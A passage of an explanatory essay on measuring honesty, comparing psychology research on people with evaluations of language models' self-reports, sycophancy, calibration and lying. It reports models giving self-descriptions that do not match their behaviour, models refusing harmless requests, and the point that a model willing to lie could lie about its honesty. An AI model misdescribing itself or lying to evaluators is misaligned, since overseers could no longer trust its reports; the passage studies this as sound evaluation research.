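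They needed a statistical model to show this because honest people can also report a win in tasks of this kind. Suppose 20% of people always claim to have won, the rest never lie, and an honest player wins 25% of the time. Everyone is perfectly consistent in whether they lie, yet claims of winning on two occasions correlate only 0.38, because many of the claims come from honest players who happened to win. Two tests can therefore have a low raw correlation even when the tendency to lie is completely stable.

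Thielmann and colleagues used tasks that closely resembled one another, whereas Hartshorne and May compared copying, lying and stealing. In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the newer result is closer to evidence of reliability than of convergent validity. People who cheat consistently in one kind of task could still differ in whether they would steal.

### Predictions made in advance

A researcher who finds a weak correlation, such as 0.3, between MASK and a deception game can call it encouraging because the tests are so different, or disappointing because both are meant to measure honesty. Stating the expected correlations beforehand leaves less room to choose an interpretation after seeing the result.

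The Trait Truthful Communication Scale is a recent example. It is a questionnaire of 15 items about a person's tendency to express beliefs accurately and without misleading anyone. Despite its name, it measures honesty in the narrow sense, since someone who sincerely states a false belief counts as truthful. Its developers had experts predict how a good measure of this tendency should correlate with 32 other scales, then gave all the questionnaires to 525 people. Austin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence to Advance Hypothesis-Driven Scale Validation*, report three of the results:

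| Other scale | Predicted correlation | Observed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Openness to experience | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Pervasive bullshitting | −0.48 | −0.45 |

The predictions covered discriminant as well as convergent validity. A correlation of 0.4 with openness would have counted against the scale, even though the other two results were good. The observed correlation was 0.00, with a 95% interval of about −0.09 to 0.09, so the experts' prediction of 0.10 was probably slightly too high, but an error that small hardly matters.

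Someone comparing honesty tests for models could likewise predict the correlations between them, for instance 0.5 between MASK and a game and 0.1 between MASK and a knowledge exam. Austin and colleagues found that ChatGPT and Gemini made such predictions about as accurately as human experts, so the exercise would take little effort. However, the correlations for eight of the nine scales in their comparison were already online, so the chatbots may have partly recalled them.

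The close match also has a limitation, because the same people filled in all the questionnaires and a flattering self-image could have affected every score. The scale's developers therefore also tested it against behaviour. In one study, 295 people privately rated a poor essay, learned that its author's cousin had recently died, and then rated it again for the author to see. A higher second rating counted as a kind lie. Scores on the truthfulness scale correlated at −0.07 with these lies, not reliably different from zero.

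A widely used questionnaire on honesty and humility correlated 0.11 with the same lies. That correlation wasn't reliably different from zero either, but it did differ reliably from the first questionnaire's. The second questionnaire also asks about generosity and modesty, so it may partly measure the kindness that motivates such lies. Two plausible measures of honesty can thus have correlations with lying of opposite sign when honesty conflicts with another virtue. BeHonest's stories, in which a model may lie to protect a burglary victim, raise the same difficulty for models.

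The developers also asked people to recall situations with particular goals, such as avoiding blame or delivering bad news. About 90% of the variance in reported truthfulness was between situations rather than between people. In a three-week diary study of ordinary conversations, the share was about half. Some of this variance is measurement error, but the contrast suggests that honesty looks more like a trait when researchers sample everyday life than when they choose situations where honesty is difficult, as in most honesty tests for models.

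### When a model's answers predict its behaviour

Questionnaires would be an easy way to predict models' behaviour if models' answers about themselves matched what they do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 11 models on four tasks. One was a card game that measures risk-taking, another tested whether a model gives in to social pressure, which they call sycophancy, and a third measured implicit bias, such as stereotyped associations between groups and words. The fourth tested honesty, in the sense of self-knowledge rather than refraining from lies, by asking for a model's confidence in two stages and measuring how reliably the model reported and updated it.

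The models answered two kinds of questionnaire. One was the Big Five, the most common personality inventory, which covers general tendencies, such as whether one is a cautious person. The other was based on the theory of planned behaviour, which holds that attitudes, social pressure and a sense of control shape a person's intention to do something, and that the intention predicts the act. Its questions are about one behaviour in one setting, such as whether the model intends to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. In people, intentions of this kind have a correlation of about 0.47 with behaviour, while the correlations for broad personality traits seldom exceed 0.20.

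Kocielnik and colleagues ran each model under 54 conditions that varied settings such as sampling temperature and system prompt. For each model, they correlated its questionnaire answers with its behaviour across those conditions, then averaged the correlations over the models. In the "same session" version, the task followed the questionnaire in the same conversation, and in the other version it began in a new one. They repeated the experiment with 30 personas (short descriptions of characters for the model to adopt) in place of the varied settings.

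| Task | Same session | Separate sessions | Separate sessions, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty (confidence) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | no reliable change |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

These figures are for the specific questionnaire. The Big Five predicted almost nothing. Its best correlations on the first three tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, and none were reliably above zero.

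The sharp drop for sycophancy shows how a questionnaire can create the agreement it is meant to detect. Models described their sycophancy fairly similarly in the two versions (a correlation of 0.59), but their actual sycophancy in one was unrelated to that in the other (−0.02). For one model, Qwen 235B, the correlation was −0.96. Having the questions in the conversation evidently changed how the models behaved afterwards, so the 0.47 is weak evidence of what a model would do for a user who hadn't asked it those questions.

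The honesty result held up better. The answers (0.81) and the behaviour (0.45) carried over between the two versions, and most of the relation between them remained. But this is an average, and the models differed widely. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same-session correlation on the honesty task was −0.73, so its confidence was less reliable in the conditions where it expressed a more favourable attitude to calibration. When all four tasks were pooled, only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a reliably positive correlation across separate sessions. Kocielnik and colleagues treat the honesty result as provisional because the design of that task ruled out one of their checks.

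On implicit bias, models showed more stereotyped associations in the conditions where they stated a stronger intention to avoid them. An auditor who believed these statements would wrongly expect less bias in those conditions.

### Comparing self-descriptions across models

Those correlations all describe how one model varies from condition to condition. A buyer needs to know whether models that describe themselves as more honest than others actually are. The relationship across models can be the opposite of the relationship within each one. For example, skilled typists are both faster and more accurate than beginners, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. Similarly, every model might be better calibrated under prompts that make it report more concern for calibration, while the models that report the most concern are the worst calibrated.

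The evidence across models is less encouraging. Contreras asked each model 300 questions, 30 times each, about habits such as refusing harmless requests. The answers correlated at 0.965 or higher between runs, so unstable answers can't explain why they barely matched people's ratings (the average correlation of 0.09 mentioned earlier). Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as about two standard deviations less guarded than the average model, while the raters found it slightly more guarded than average. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, while the raters found it almost two standard deviations more guarded than average.

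The low figure does not conflict with Kocielnik and colleagues' 0.53, because one compares models with each other and the other compares each model with itself. The questions also differ, since Contreras asked about broad habits and the successful questionnaire covered a specific task.

Honesty was not among the five traits found with Contreras's questionnaire, and a questionnaire about honesty would probably do no better. Contreras suggests that training may teach models to describe themselves as careful regardless of how they behave, and developers have at least as much reason to want their models to sound honest as to sound careful. A model that is willing to lie could also lie when answering questions about its honesty.

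Ren and colleagues found a moderate correlation between lying on MASK and how much models valued honest outcomes, as inferred from their choices. This is the closest evidence on lying itself. Inferring values from choices may work better than asking models how honest they are, because a model would have to choose consistently many times to appear more honest than it is.

### Where the comparison with people breaks down

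The arithmetic of aggregation applies to models as well as to children, but it is less clear what counts as an individual model. A child remains the same person across ten tests, whereas a model can play a politician's press officer or an accountant, and its honesty may change with the role. An evaluator has to decide whether a score describes the model's default behaviour, its average over many roles, or one model with one system prompt. In Serapio-García and colleagues' study, the personality questionnaires agreed well across differently prompted versions of a model, so their agreement applies to scores of the last kind.

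Giving a model a persona doesn't reliably make its self-descriptions predict its behaviour. In Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment, personas made self-descriptions more stable between sessions in 75% of the combinations of model and task. Yet none of the nine models whose answers had failed to predict their behaviour across sessions improved enough to pass, and on the honesty task the average correlation fell. A company that gives its assistant a scrupulous persona may therefore find that the assistant describes itself as scrupulous more consistently without behaving more scrupulously.

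It is also uncertain whether a trait means the same thing in a model as in a person, which Ye and colleagues regard as a fundamental question for the field. They use "construct" for systematic patterns in a model's responses, without claiming any psychological state behind them. By this definition, MASK and a deception game can measure a common construct if their results are related in the right way, whether or not the model has anything like a conscience. But then there is no reason to expect models to show the pattern found in people. Children's honesty comes from upbringing and experience, whereas a developer can train a model against one kind of lie and overlook another.

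A pattern across models, such as Petrova and Burden's general alignment factor, also does not necessarily hold within any single model. Psychologists have to be equally careful when they use differences between people to infer how one person works.

The most practical difference between studying people and studying models is in how many subjects are available and how often each can be tested. If 11,000 children take two tests and the scores correlate at 0.20, the 95% interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.22. For 25 independent models with the same correlation, it runs from −0.21 to 0.55, and real models are not independent. Psychologists can usually recruit more subjects, but they can test each person only a few times, because people remember earlier attempts. An evaluator can give a model the same test hundreds of times without this problem. Evaluators of models can therefore adopt Epstein's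 remedy by adding many different tests, but the interval around each correlation will stay wide until more developers train models of their own.
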